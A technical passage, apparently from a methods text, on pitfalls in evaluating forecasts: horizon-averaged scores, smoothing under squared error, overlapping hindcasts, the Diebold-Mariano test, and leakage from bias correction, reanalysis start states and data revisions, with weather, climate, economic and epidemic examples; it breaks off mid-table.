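Averages of this kind are standard in machine-learning research on long time series. Most papers use the same few datasets and four horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces this convention to a neural network called Informer. A step is ten minutes in one dataset, an hour in another and a day in a third, so 720 steps can mean five days, thirty days or two years.

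The score for each horizon is already an average over every step up to that horizon. Many papers, including *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025), then average the four scores. *Compose the Horizon* (2026) gives these averages in its main tables and the scores for separate horizons in an appendix. Because all four horizons include the first 96 steps, those steps get 48% of the weight in the final figure. The last 384 steps, more than half of the longest forecast, get 13%. In the score for the 720-step horizon alone, the first 96 steps get 13% of the weight and the last 384 get 53%.

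Growing errors have the opposite effect, since distant steps usually contribute more error each. Over leads 1 to 20 of the autoregressive series, the first five leads produce only 14% of the best forecast's total squared error. A model that doubled the squared error at those five leads would therefore have about the same average as one that increased it by 16% at the other fifteen. Which of the two is better depends on when the user has to act.

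Rankings change with the horizon on these benchmarks. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) compares nine models on one series from ETTm2, a dataset recorded at an electricity transformer. Autoformer had the lowest squared error at 96 steps but came seventh at 720. FiLM came fifth at 96 steps and first at 720, and had the lowest average error across horizons. Choosing FiLM for a one-day forecast (96 steps of 15 minutes) because of that average would therefore mean passing over four models with lower error at that horizon. However, the differences at 96 steps are small, and the comparison covers only one series.

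*A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) split the 28-day test period of M5, a retail sales forecasting competition, into two halves and ranked the entries on each, using more than 40,000 series. On one error measure, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.14, so a high rank in the first fortnight did not predict a high rank in the second. The second fortnight differed in both lead time and calendar dates, so the split can't separate their effects.

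The way the scores are combined may matter much less when the same forecasters are good at every lead. In a forecasting course described in *Learning to forecast* (2022), organisers scored participants on three quantities at five horizons, then combined the fifteen results in three ways, by adding up ranks, skill scores or raw errors. Every pair of final rankings had a correlation of at least 98.4%, but the combined rankings don't show who was best at any one horizon.

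### Recursive, direct and multi-step training

Rankings change with lead partly because models forecast distant leads in different ways. A *recursive* forecast uses a model trained to predict one step ahead and feeds each output back in as the next input. A *direct* forecast uses a separate model for each lead, trained on pairs of values that far apart. Ahnaf and Sarkar used the direct method, with one model for each of their three months.

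Recursive forecasting needs only one model and can run to any lead, but errors in the model compound with each step, as they did for the forecaster who used 0.95 instead of 0.9. A direct model would estimate the twenty-step relationship from the data, so it could not compound a one-step error.

The gap between direct and recursive forecasts can be large when a one-step model misses part of the structure. Suppose a slow series with $a = 0.99$ is measured with a gauge whose noise makes up half the variance of the readings. The correlation between successive readings is 0.495. A recursive model fitted to these readings multiplies by 0.495 at each step, so after five steps it predicts only 3% of today's departure from average. The true correlation at lead 5 is 0.476, because the noise in one reading does not carry over to the next. At that lead, the direct forecast has a skill score of 0.23 against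 climatology and the recursive forecast has 0.03.

Direct forecasting has disadvantages too. Each model uses only one relationship in the data, so its estimate is noisier when the series is short. If the one-step model is right, the recursive forecast is usually more accurate. Separately trained models can also produce forecasts for neighbouring days that don't form a plausible path.

Machine-learning papers often use "direct" in a slightly different sense, for a single network that outputs all 720 steps at once. Ma, Mu and colleagues tested whether the network's output length should match the horizon on which it is scored (*To See Far, Look Close*, 2026). They trained eight existing models to output 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps, and fed the shorter outputs back in as input until the forecast was long enough.

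On ETTh1, an hourly dataset from electricity transformers, the ranking of models at 720 steps depended on how many steps they produced at a time. When they produced all 720 at once, which is the usual setup, a simple linear model called DLinear had a squared error of 0.488 and PatchTST, a more complex transformer network, had 0.521. When they produced 96 steps at a time, DLinear had 0.481 and PatchTST had 0.455. Another transformer network, iTransformer, also moved from behind DLinear to ahead of it. A paper that used only the usual setup would have reported that the linear model was better for long forecasts.

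Training a model to forecast many steps also worsens its near-term forecasts. PatchTST's error over the first 96 steps was 0.479 when it was trained to forecast 720 steps and 0.405 when it was trained to forecast 96. Ma and colleagues compared the direction in which each part of the forecast pushed the network's parameters during training with the overall direction. The most distant steps agreed with it most and the nearest steps least, so the network mostly fitted the distant steps.

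Their percentage gains can never be negative, because they compare the best of four output lengths with the one that matches the horizon. The advantage also depends on the dataset. On Weather, switching PatchTST from 720-step to 96-step outputs slightly raised its error at 720 steps, from 0.340 to 0.345.

A third approach, *multi-step training*, keeps a one-step model but trains it on the error of its own fed-back forecasts, so it learns to handle errors in its own input. Most AI weather models use some version of it. FastNet, built by the UK Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, forecasts six hours at a time. Daub, Dunstan and colleagues first trained it on single steps and then fine-tuned it on progressively longer chains of steps (*Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model*, 2025).

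Each extra step in the chain generally improved temperature forecasts several days ahead but made the six-hour forecast slightly worse. Beyond about seven steps, the forecasts stopped improving and only became blurrier. The team chose seven steps, which is 42 hours, although they describe it as 48.

Daub and colleagues then compared FastNet with the Met Office's physics-based Global Model over 2022, which they had kept out of the training data. FastNet had the lower error for nearly all variables and leads. Its advantage was generally largest around 48 hours, which they attribute to fine-tuning the model on leads of up to 48 hours. The exception was the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, where the Global Model was better for the first four days.

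The explanation for the peak is plausible but unproven. The plot shows the comparison only every 12 hours, so it can't distinguish a peak at 42 hours from one at 48. A percentage advantage would tend to shrink at long leads for any pair of models, because both approach the point where forecasts carry no information. A better test would compare versions of FastNet fine-tuned to 24, 48 and 96 hours with the Global Model to see whether the peak moved. The two models also started from different data and were scored against different references, ERA5 for FastNet and the Met Office's own analysis for the Global Model.

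### Why squared error favours smooth forecasts

The blurring in FastNet is a predictable result of training on squared error. If a model forecasts a storm 200 km from where it occurs, the error counts twice, once where the storm occurred and once where the model put it. Forecasters call this the *double penalty*. A forecast that smears a faint, unrealistic storm over the whole area has a lower squared error.

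The size of the effect follows from an identity. Let $s_f$ be the standard deviation of the forecast's departures from climatology, which meteorologists call *forecast activity*, and let $s_o$ be the same quantity for the observations. Once any constant bias has been removed,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = s_f^2 + s_o^2 - 2\,s_f\,s_o\,\mathrm{AC} ,$$

where AC is the anomaly correlation. With AC fixed, the error is smallest when $s_f = \mathrm{AC}\times s_o$. A forecaster can reach that point by shrinking every anomaly by the same factor, which adds no knowledge about the weather. The table sets $s_o$ to 1.

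| Anomaly correlation | Error with realistic activity | Error after the best shrinkage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 35% |

The reduction is $(1-\mathrm{AC})/2$, the same formula as for skill against persistence in the autoregressive series. The formulas match because persistence has full activity, and the best forecast of that series is persistence shrunk by the right amount. Anomaly correlation falls with lead, so smoothing reduces the error only a little on day 1 but a lot on day 10.

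This also explains why XGBoost missed droughts. A forecast with a correlation of 0.3 and the ideal shrinkage varies only 0.3 times as much as the real index, so it reaches the drought threshold of −1 only when it is more than three of its own standard deviations below average. The best network for the three-month index was shrunk almost exactly as the formula predicts. One month ahead, its correlation with the observations was 0.77 and its spread was 0.775 of the observed spread. This shrinkage minimizes squared error, but the forecast detects droughts poorly unless the user moves the threshold closer to zero or uses a probability forecast instead.

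Activity is easy to report, and it distinguishes models that have similar errors. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) found that Pangu-Weather matched the root-mean-square error of ECMWF's physics-based forecast at lead times beyond three days. The two had similar activity, so Pangu-Weather hadn't matched the error by smoothing its forecasts. *Learning to Advect* (2026) found that two other AI models, FuXi and Baguan, lost activity beyond about day five for several variables. Training can also reduce smoothing. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), fine-tuning GraphCast with a different loss function reduced the size of the smallest features it could represent from about 1,250 km to 160 km.

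Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, split the squared error into two parts to show what smoothing does. *Information error* is the part of the observed anomaly that the forecast failed to capture, and *noise error* comes from forecast features unrelated to what happened:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \left|\,s_o - s_f\,\mathrm{AC}\,\right|, \qquad \mathrm{NE} = s_f\sqrt{1-\mathrm{AC}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \mathrm{IE}^2 + \mathrm{NE}^2 .$$

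For an anomaly correlation of 0.6, the best shrinkage cuts noise error from 0.80 to 0.48 but raises information error from 0.40 to 0.64. Total error still falls, so the usual score improves.

Over the year to February 2025, GraphCast had a lower root-mean-square error than ECMWF's physics-based forecast. On information error, GraphCast still led at the 500-hectopascal level, by about 12 hours of skill. For temperature and other variables near the surface, the ECMWF forecast was as good or better, so much of GraphCast's apparent advantage there came from lower activity.

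Information error can also be manipulated, because exaggerating anomalies can lower it just as damping them can lower squared error. With an anomaly correlation of 0.6, multiplying realistic anomalies by 1.67 reduces information error to zero but more than doubles the total squared error. Information error is best read alongside activity and total error, and Bonavita and Geer themselves recommend using it with other measures.

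### Ensemble means and probabilistic scores

The most effective way to smooth a forecast is to average an ensemble. Suppose the ensemble members and the real weather are all independent draws from the same distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error is then $2\sigma^2$ for a single member and $\sigma^2(1+1/N)$ for the average of $N$ members. With 50 members, the average has about half the squared error of a typical member, even though each member is by assumption as realistic as the weather itself.

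The ranking of ECMWF's ensemble mean and control run depends on the score. At day 10 over the northern hemisphere, the ensemble mean had an anomaly correlation above 0.7, against about 0.6 for the control run, which starts from the best estimate of the current state without added perturbations. But by the measure in *Separating the signal from the noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2026), the mean contained about 12% less information than the control run. Bonavita and Geer stress that the mean's information error was the same as that of any perturbed member.

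Averaging the ensemble improves the forecast more than shrinking the control run by a constant factor. Shrinking would leave the control run's anomaly correlation at 0.6, so its squared error could not fall below 0.64 of the observed variance. The ensemble mean's correlation of 0.7 allows an error as low as 0.51. Averaging does better because it removes the features on which members disagree and keeps those they share. The mean is the better choice for a single number with the smallest expected error, while the individual members are better for a plausible picture of the weather on day 10 or the chance of an extreme.

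Probabilistic scores evaluate the whole ensemble. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, averages $0.56\sigma$ for the correct distribution, $0.80\sigma$ for its mean issued as a single forecast, and $1.13\sigma$ for one random member. A smooth single forecast still scores better than a realistic one, but the correct distribution scores better than both. If smoothing makes the ensemble members too similar, the ensemble's score moves towards that of the mean alone.

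On such a score, the ranking therefore depends partly on how the evaluator treats single-number forecasts. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of pretrained time-series models, treats a single number as a distribution with no width. This is the normal convention, but it means a model with excellent point forecasts can lose to a less accurate one that gives a reasonable spread.

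The reverse problem arises when an evaluator takes one sample from a probabilistic model. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind forecasts with measurements at 12 stations from 2016 to 2022, at lead times of 6 to 72 hours. It tested GraphCast, which gives one forecast, and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. It also tested FourCastNet 3, which can generate an ensemble, but used a single random sample from it.

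HRES had the lowest error at every lead time. FourCastNet 3 was generally second up to 30 hours and last at 72 hours. The overall errors were 2.89 m/s for HRES, 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3, and only the difference between HRES and FourCastNet 3 was statistically significant. The test design may explain some of FourCastNet 3's decline, because it was scored on a single sample, which incurs the full double penalty, and that penalty grows with lead time. Averaging many samples would probably have lowered its error, though perhaps not by much, because a good part of the error at these stations comes from fjords and mountains that none of the grids can resolve.

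The ranking changed for observed winds of at least 10.8 m/s. FourCastNet 3 had the lowest error at 5.77 m/s, followed by GraphCast at 6.01 and HRES at 6.05, and all three underestimated wind speed by about 5 m/s on average. This makes sense because a sample that keeps realistic variability should do better in strong winds than a smoothed forecast. But selecting cases by observed wind speed also favours any model that leans towards high values. It excludes false alarms, where a model forecasts strong winds that don't occur.

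## How many independent tests a past record contains

A hindcast can produce thousands of forecasts from a few years of data, but most of them overlap, so they provide far fewer independent tests. A ranking based on them can be much less certain than it would be if every forecast were an independent test.

### Overlapping forecasts

A model that makes a thirty-day forecast every day for ten years produces about 3,650 forecasts, but those ten years contain only about 120 thirty-day windows that don't overlap. An unforeseen shock on 15 March adds error to the forecasts made on both 1 and 2 March. In general, two forecasts made $h$ steps ahead, with start times $j$ steps apart, share $h-j$ shocks when $j < h$, so their errors are correlated.

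For a random walk, the correlation between two such errors is $1-j/h$. If the shocks are normally distributed, the correlation between the squared errors is the square of that. The average of $n$ overlapping squared errors is then as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{h}\right)^2}$$

independent ones. With 3,650 thirty-day forecasts, the denominator is about 20 and the effective number is 182. This is more than 120 because the in-between origins add a little information. It is not much, though, since starting a forecast every ten days instead of every day would still give 173. At a ninety-day horizon, daily origins are worth only about 61 independent cases.

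An evaluator who treats the 3,650 errors as independent will underestimate the standard error of their average by a factor of about 4.5. Shi and colleagues found the same problem in climate hindcasts of four-year averages. Hindcasts started in each of 46 years, but neighbouring ones shared most of their target period, so the sample was equivalent to only about ten independent cases.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

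The standard way to check whether one model is really more accurate than another is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. It works with any measure of error and has five steps, including a later correction for small samples:

1. For each origin $t$, subtract the second model's loss (its squared error, for example) from the first model's. Call the difference $d_t$.
2. Average the $n$ differences to get $\bar d$.
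3. Estimate the *long-run variance*, which allows for the overlap. If $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ steps apart, and $\hat\gamma_0$ their ordinary variance, the estimate is $\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$.
4. Compute $\mathrm{DM} = \sqrt{n}\,\bar d/\hat\omega$. Under the hypothesis that the models are equally accurate, this follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.
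5. Multiply the result by $c=\sqrt{\dfrac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$ and compare it with the wider Student's *t* distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold added the fifth step in 1997. It makes little difference for 361 forecasts made four steps ahead, where $c$ is 0.99. For 14 such forecasts, $c$ is 0.75 and the *t* threshold is 2.16, so the uncorrected statistic must exceed 2.88 instead of 1.96.

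Even with the correction, the test is unreliable in small samples. The covariances in step 3 come from few pairs of forecasts, and their sum can be so negative that the estimated variance falls below zero. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that this happened 5–12% of the time in simulations with 16 forecasts made four steps ahead. A common remedy is to switch to an estimator that cannot go negative when this happens, but a test designed to give false positives 10% of the time then gave them 17–18% of the time. Harvey and colleagues had better results with a test by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone, which gave false positives 9–10% of the time. It estimates the variance from the slow fluctuations in the differences and uses stricter thresholds.

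Stopping at $h-1$ is also an assumption. Shin and Schor (2026) point out in *ForeComp* that the differences can stay correlated for longer if the forecasts are not optimal or the models are misspecified. Their software offers several newer tests that allow for this, and one is simple enough to do by hand. The evaluator cuts the record into a few non-overlapping blocks, averages the differences within each block, and runs an ordinary *t*-test on the block averages.

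The choice of test can determine whether one forecast is significantly better than another. Shin and Schor compared a survey of professional forecasters with a no-change forecast of US output growth over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The survey was significantly better under all three standard tests but under none of the four newer ones. One standard test gave a statistic of 2.24 against a threshold of 1.96, while one newer test gave 2.26 against a threshold of about 2.64. They recommend trusting the newer tests when the two groups disagree.

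From 1985 to 2007, about 90 quarters, the survey's typical error was 32% smaller than that of a no-change forecast, and the difference was highly significant on a standard test. Forty quarters were probably too few to confirm this advantage with a stricter test.

A model's advantage may also change over time, for instance if it helps only in recessions. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu showed that this change inflates the variance estimate in the Diebold–Mariano test, which can hide a real difference in accuracy.

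### Rare events

When two models differ mainly in how they handle rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of forecasts. Coelho (2026) proves this for prediction intervals and extreme quantiles in *Comparing tail forecasts*. The usual score for an interval is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. When the outcome falls inside both models' intervals, the narrower one scores better by the difference in width, which was known beforehand. The evaluator learns something new only on days when the outcome falls outside at least one interval.

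A trading year of 250 days contains about six losses beyond a well-calibrated 97.5% threshold, so a comparison of models over that year depends on about six cases. At the 99% level the expected number is 2.5, and there is an 8% chance of none. In a year with none, the less cautious model scores better, however bad it is. The difference will tend to be significant under the Diebold–Mariano test, because the daily differences are small and steady.

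Coelho compared six risk models on seven stock indices in 250-day windows. When the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted that result 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when the test favoured the more cautious model.

Rare events also tend to cluster. The Bangladesh drought test in the previous section had 119 drought months, but they came from eight neighbouring divisions over six years. A single dry spell can account for many of those months, so the test may have included only a small number of separate droughts.

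### Short climate hindcasts

Seasonal forecasts can be tested on only one winter a year, and few winters are unusual. Forecasting centres usually run hindcasts over 20–30 years (Weisheimer, Befort and colleagues, 2020, *Seasonal Forecasts of the Twentieth Century*). The 23 winters that Comer and colleagues used to study the North Atlantic Oscillation include two very strong El Niños, in 1997–98 and 2015–16. Neither was as strong as the El Niño that the WMO forecast in October 2026, so hindcasts of those winters do not test skill in an event that strong.

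Adding ensemble members doesn't increase the number of independent tests. Simulating each winter 132 times gives a better estimate of what the model predicts, but each winter still has only one outcome to compare with that prediction.

The table shows how widely a measured correlation can vary by chance. It gives the range that would contain 95% of the measured values if the true correlation between forecasts and outcomes were 0.3.

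| Winters in the hindcast | 20 | 30 | 42 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of measured correlations | −0.16 to 0.66 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.55 | 0.12 to 0.46 |

The measured skill of a hindcast can change greatly with the years tested. Shi and colleagues examined eight models' forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation. An older ECMWF model had a statistically significant correlation of 0.45 with observations in 1980–2001, but −0.42 in 1960–1979 and −0.12 over the whole period. A Météo-France model scored 0.26 in the earlier period and 0.59 in the later one. A model from Kiel, tested on a slightly different version of the index, scored 0.60 in the earlier period and 0.11 in the later one. A choice between these models based on twenty years of data would have depended on which years were used.

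Weisheimer and colleagues extended the record by running ECMWF's model from starting points throughout 1901–2010. The correlation for the North Atlantic Oscillation was about 0.3 over the full period. It was high in the early decades, much lower in the middle of the century, and 0.55 in the most recent thirty years. The researchers argue that poor observations can't explain the mid-century dip, because observations were even scarcer in the early decades. They suggest the climate itself became less predictable for a time.

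Skill may have changed over the century, but the evidence for the North Atlantic is weak. Weisheimer and colleagues plot skill for 80 thirty-year windows, each sharing 29 winters with the next, so the smooth curve contains fewer than four independent estimates. The recent correlation of 0.55 is also within the range that a constant correlation of 0.3 would produce. The evidence is somewhat stronger for El Niño. The model's correlation with the air-pressure index that tracks El Niño was 0.91 over the century but fell below 0.8 between the 1930s and 1960s, whereas a constant correlation of 0.91 would rarely give less than 0.82 over thirty years.

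If predictability varies from decade to decade, a hindcast over recent decades may overstate skill in the next few. Including older winters reduces the noise but makes the test less relevant, because the starting data were worse and the climate was different.

### A large test and a clean one

*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) reports a large test and a clean test of the same five models. Each model forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, for the next 96 hours in nine price zones in Norway and Sweden. Three were pretrained: Amazon's Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which the French company Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026. The other two, a seasonal autoregressive model and a decision-tree method, were baselines fitted separately to each zone.

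The larger test used daily forecast origins throughout 2025. Mistral doesn't disclose what Timestral was trained on, so the training data may include that year. The cleaner test was a holdout that started the day after the model's release. Nicolaysen fixed and timestamped the design and the analysis code before making any forecast with a pretrained model.

He also calculated the *minimum detectable effect* in advance. This is the smallest true difference that a test has a good chance of finding, here an 80% chance at the 5% significance level. With $c$ and $t$ from step 5 of the Diebold–Mariano test,

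$$\mathrm{MDE} = \frac{t_{0.975,\,n-1}+t_{0.80,\,n-1}}{c}\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{n}} .$$

He took $\omega^2$ from the difference between the two baselines in 2025, which gave 7.65. The horizon $h$ is 4 because a 96-hour forecast overlaps with the forecasts from the next three days. Errors are average percentage errors, so differences between models are in percentage points.

| | 2025 test | Post-release holdout |
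|---|---|---|
| Daily origins | 361 | 14 |
| Four-day windows that don't overlap | 91 | 4 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 0.413 | 2.989 |
| Advantage of the pretrained models | 0.95 to 1.35 | 0.73 to 1.33 |
| Result in all six comparisons | Pretrained model better | Not determined |

The pretrained models had a similar advantage in both tests, but in the holdout it was far too small to detect reliably with 14 forecast origins. Under the rule fixed in advance, Nicolaysen reported all six holdout comparisons as "not determined", which he distinguishes from finding the models equally good.

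Four of the six holdout differences had *p*-values below 0.05, but those *p*-values are doubtful, so they are weak evidence that the rule is too strict. In the holdout comparison of the larger Timestral model with the decision-tree baseline, the test statistic was −17.97, which implies a standard error of 0.07 points. The same comparison over 361 origins had a standard error of 0.11. Fourteen forecasts are very unlikely to give a more precise estimate than 361, so the variance estimate was probably far too small. Nicolaysen estimated the variance in much the same way as the simulations that produced too many false positives, including switching to another estimator when the first estimate is negative.

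The 2025 data give a steadier estimate of the variance. If that estimate is used for the holdout too, the six statistics fall between 1.2 and 2.5 in absolute value, and only the two for the larger Timestral model exceed 1.96, so "not determined" is a fair description of four comparisons and a cautious one for the other two. The same caution should apply to the study's probability forecasts, which the rule didn't cover. The pretrained models beat the autoregressive baseline on these with *p*-values below 0.0001, but those values also come from 14 origins.

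Whether the large 2025 test or the clean holdout gives the better estimate depends on how much leakage there is. By the planning figures, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15 points in the 2025 test and 0.74 in the holdout. If leakage added $b$ points to the pretrained models' advantage in 2025, the larger test would still have the smaller expected squared error for any $b$ below $\sqrt{0.74^2-0.15^2}$, or about 0.72 points. That is more than half of the measured advantage. The holdout's error can be calculated, but nobody outside Mistral can quantify $b$. More data reduces random error but not the bias from leakage.

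Nicolaysen also started a live log of daily forecasts from every model in November 2026. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 1.2 points takes about 50 origins, which the log could reach around the end of December if few days are lost. Those origins would all come from one early winter, so the result might not hold in summer.

Seasonal forecasters can test a winter forecast only once a year, so they would need about 85 years of forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from zero. They have to rely on hindcasts, even though information from after the hindcast dates may have influenced the model.

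## What a hindcast knows that a live forecast would not

Information from after the forecast origin can reach a model, or its scoring, through quite ordinary data handling. This is *leakage*, and it needs no carelessness on anyone's part. It can happen when modellers correct a bias, choose a starting state, download a data series or smooth it. (It also happens when training and test periods overlap, when someone picks the best of many models after seeing their scores, and when a language model has memorised the outcomes.)

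### Correcting the model's bias

When forecasters correct a climate model's drift, the result depends on which hindcasts they average. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, tested this on nine climate models' forecasts of the Niño 3.4 temperature. They split the record into 1982–1998 and 1999–2015, and scored the forecasts for the later period.

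The *fair* correction subtracts each model's average forecast in 1982–1998, separately for each calendar month and lead. The *unfair* correction subtracts the average forecast from the later period, which nobody could have calculated until that period was over. Many published assessments of El Niño forecasts use the unfair correction. In each case, the researchers measured observed anomalies against the average for the same years used to correct the forecasts.

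They then counted how often each version came closer to the observed temperature. At leads of 0 and 1 month, neither had a clear advantage. At three months, four models scored about the same either way, while four others did better with the unfair correction. By six months the unfair version was closer more often for every model but one, and for the second group of four it was closer in about 80% of the comparisons.

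The rankings changed too. Two models from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory were among the best at six months with the unfair correction and among the worst with the fair one, so applying the same unfair correction to every model doesn't make the comparison fair. With the fair correction, the climate models were about as good as a simple regression on the current temperature, or a bit worse.

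The arithmetic shows what the unfair correction gains. For a given month and lead, let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the model's average error before correction in the earlier and later periods. The fair correction subtracts $B_1$ from each error in the later period and the unfair one subtracts $B_2$, which leaves errors that average exactly zero. So

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{fair}} = \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{unfair}} + (B_2 - B_1)^2 .$$

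At a six-month lead, one model's fair forecasts were about 1°C too warm on average, twice the 0.5°C departure that defines an El Niño. If the errors around that average are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6°C, a 1°C bias makes the unfair forecast closer to the observed temperature than the fair one 80% of the time.

The bias shifted because it depends on the state of the climate. The tropical Pacific was slightly cooler after 1999 than before, but the models' long-lead forecasts were warmer, with El Niños too warm and La Niñas too weak. A model that has just started is still close to the observed ocean, so it has little bias to shift. The change in bias grew with lead time in all nine models, and beyond about three months it became the main difference between the two corrections.

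A common remedy is *cross-validation*, which WMO guidelines describe as best practice. It leaves the year being forecast out of the average. Risbey and colleagues left out one, three, five and seven years around each forecast, and even with seven the corrected forecasts were practically identical to the unfair ones. With 17 years in the average, leaving out one only multiplies every corrected error by 17/16. This removes the small advantage a year gets from helping to set its own correction, but the other 16 years have the same shifted bias.

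A fair bias correction uses only hindcasts from before the forecast origin. A correction fixed in 1998 is stricter than necessary, because a live forecaster in 2015 would have had 17 more years of data. When the researchers moved the reference period forward with each forecast, so that it always ended before the forecast began, the climate models scored somewhat better. The researchers also ask modelling groups to publish uncorrected output, so that anyone can apply the same correction to all the models. The score from a correction that uses later data is still useful as an estimate of how good a model would be without its bias.

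A small test can be unreliable even when the correction is fair. For the onset of El Niño, the climate models beat the regression at every lead when the test covered the later years, but only matched it when the researchers swapped the two periods and tested on the earlier years. For the onset of La Niña, the pattern reversed. The models' bias had happened to shift toward one kind of event, and each test contained only a handful of onsets.

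### Starting states that contain later observations

A weather forecast starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines a short model run with observations from before and after its nominal time. The observation window for the ERA5 reanalysis sometimes extends later than the one ECMWF uses for its live forecasts.

| Starting state | Nominal time (UTC) | Latest observation |
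|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 00:00 and 12:00 | 9 hours later |
| ERA5 | 06:00 and 18:00 | 3 hours later |
| ECMWF's operational analysis | All four | 3 hours later |

An AI model that starts from ERA5 at noon has six more hours of observations than the physics-based forecast it is compared with. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, estimates that this advantage is worth about six hours of forecast skill, and shows that ECMWF's own model also improves with the longer observation window.

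*GraphCast* (2022) avoided the mismatch by starting its test forecasts only at 06:00 and 18:00. It also scored them only at those hours, because the analysis used as truth has an assimilation window too. Forecasts started at 00:00 and 12:00 were visibly better, and some of the gain persisted to long leads. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) draws on the same experiments but calls the effect small, particularly at long leads, and mostly uses all four starting times.

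Both descriptions can be right. If errors double every one to two days, six hours of error growth accounts for roughly 8–16% of the error early in the forecast, and less as growth slows. For comparison, the overall wind errors of the three models in the Norwegian station test differed by about 2%.

ERA5 also arrives too late for live use. The preliminary version is released about five days behind real time and the final one after two to three months, according to Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*. They started four AI models on 24 dates in 2023 from ERA5, from the US weather service's operational analysis and from an analysis produced by another AI system. Forecasts started from the two alternatives generally had larger errors. But the researchers scored every forecast against ERA5, which favours those that start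 from it. They attribute the gap to the models' training on ERA5 rather than to ERA5 being more accurate. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) notes that ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model on a 31 km grid, while the current operational analysis uses a 9 km grid and treats the ocean differently.

Seo and colleagues substantially reduced the loss by adjusting the starting state until a short forecast from it agreed with observations. Their main experiments used observations from up to six hours after the nominal start, so some of the improvement may come from the same kind of look-ahead.

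The measured effect on well-known models is modest. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) compares 2020 forecasts from versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ERA5 with forecasts from versions that start from the operational analysis. With each version scored against its own analysis, the largest gap was in Pangu-Weather's one-day temperature forecast, where the skill score was 0.865 from ERA5 and 0.843 from the operational analysis. The gap was no more than 0.018 in any of the other 29 combinations of model, variable and lead. For temperature, though, whether the AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast depended on which analysis was used as the truth.

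One remedy is to give the physics-based model the same advantage. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) includes ten-day runs of an ECMWF model that start from ERA5, although that model is older and coarser than the operational one and so easier to beat. Another is to run each model on the data feed it uses in operation. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) did this for Google's model and ECMWF's AI ensemble from 1 July to 11 August 2026, after Google's training data ended. Google's model was ahead by about 10% on upper-air variables in the first week. The test covered only six weeks, and the final satellite rainfall data wasn't available yet.

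Starting from ERA5 is harmless when both models do so and only the difference between them matters. For example, *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) compares AI models with lower-precision copies of themselves.

The nominal start date of a seasonal hindcast doesn't reflect the delay that late input data can cause in a live forecast. van den Dool and Saha (2010), in *Use of re-analyses and re-forecasts at NCEP*, describe a 31-year reanalysis that the US weather service built largely to provide starting states for hindcasts. The service's earlier live seasonal forecasts had run days or even weeks late, partly because some input data arrived late.

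Hindcasts can also be at a disadvantage, because those for earlier years start from less accurate states than a live forecast would today. In that reanalysis, the typical mismatch between six-hour forecasts and pressure observations over the southern oceans fell from about 2 hectopascals in 1979 to 1.1 in 2009.

### Data that changed after publication

Many official figures change after their first release as late reports arrive and statisticians correct errors. The version available on a given date is called a *vintage*. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes a real-time test, which uses the vintage from each forecast origin, from a pseudo-real-time test, which uses today's figures up to the origin. A pseudo-real-time test can exaggerate performance because the last few values before the origin are cleaner than the ones available at the time.

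Data revisions explain most of a prominent result in epidemic forecasting. Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a Google AI system, which writes its own forecasting software, had outperformed the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They compared forecasts of weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, up to three weeks ahead. The AI system's weighted interval score, which averages the width-plus-penalty score over several prediction intervals, was 25.9 against 29.1 for the CDC forecast, an improvement of 11%. But the AI system used final figures, whereas the CDC forecasters had only provisional ones.

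In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed.

| Later change in the last figure | Up to 1% | 1–5% | 5–10% | 10–25% | Over 25% |
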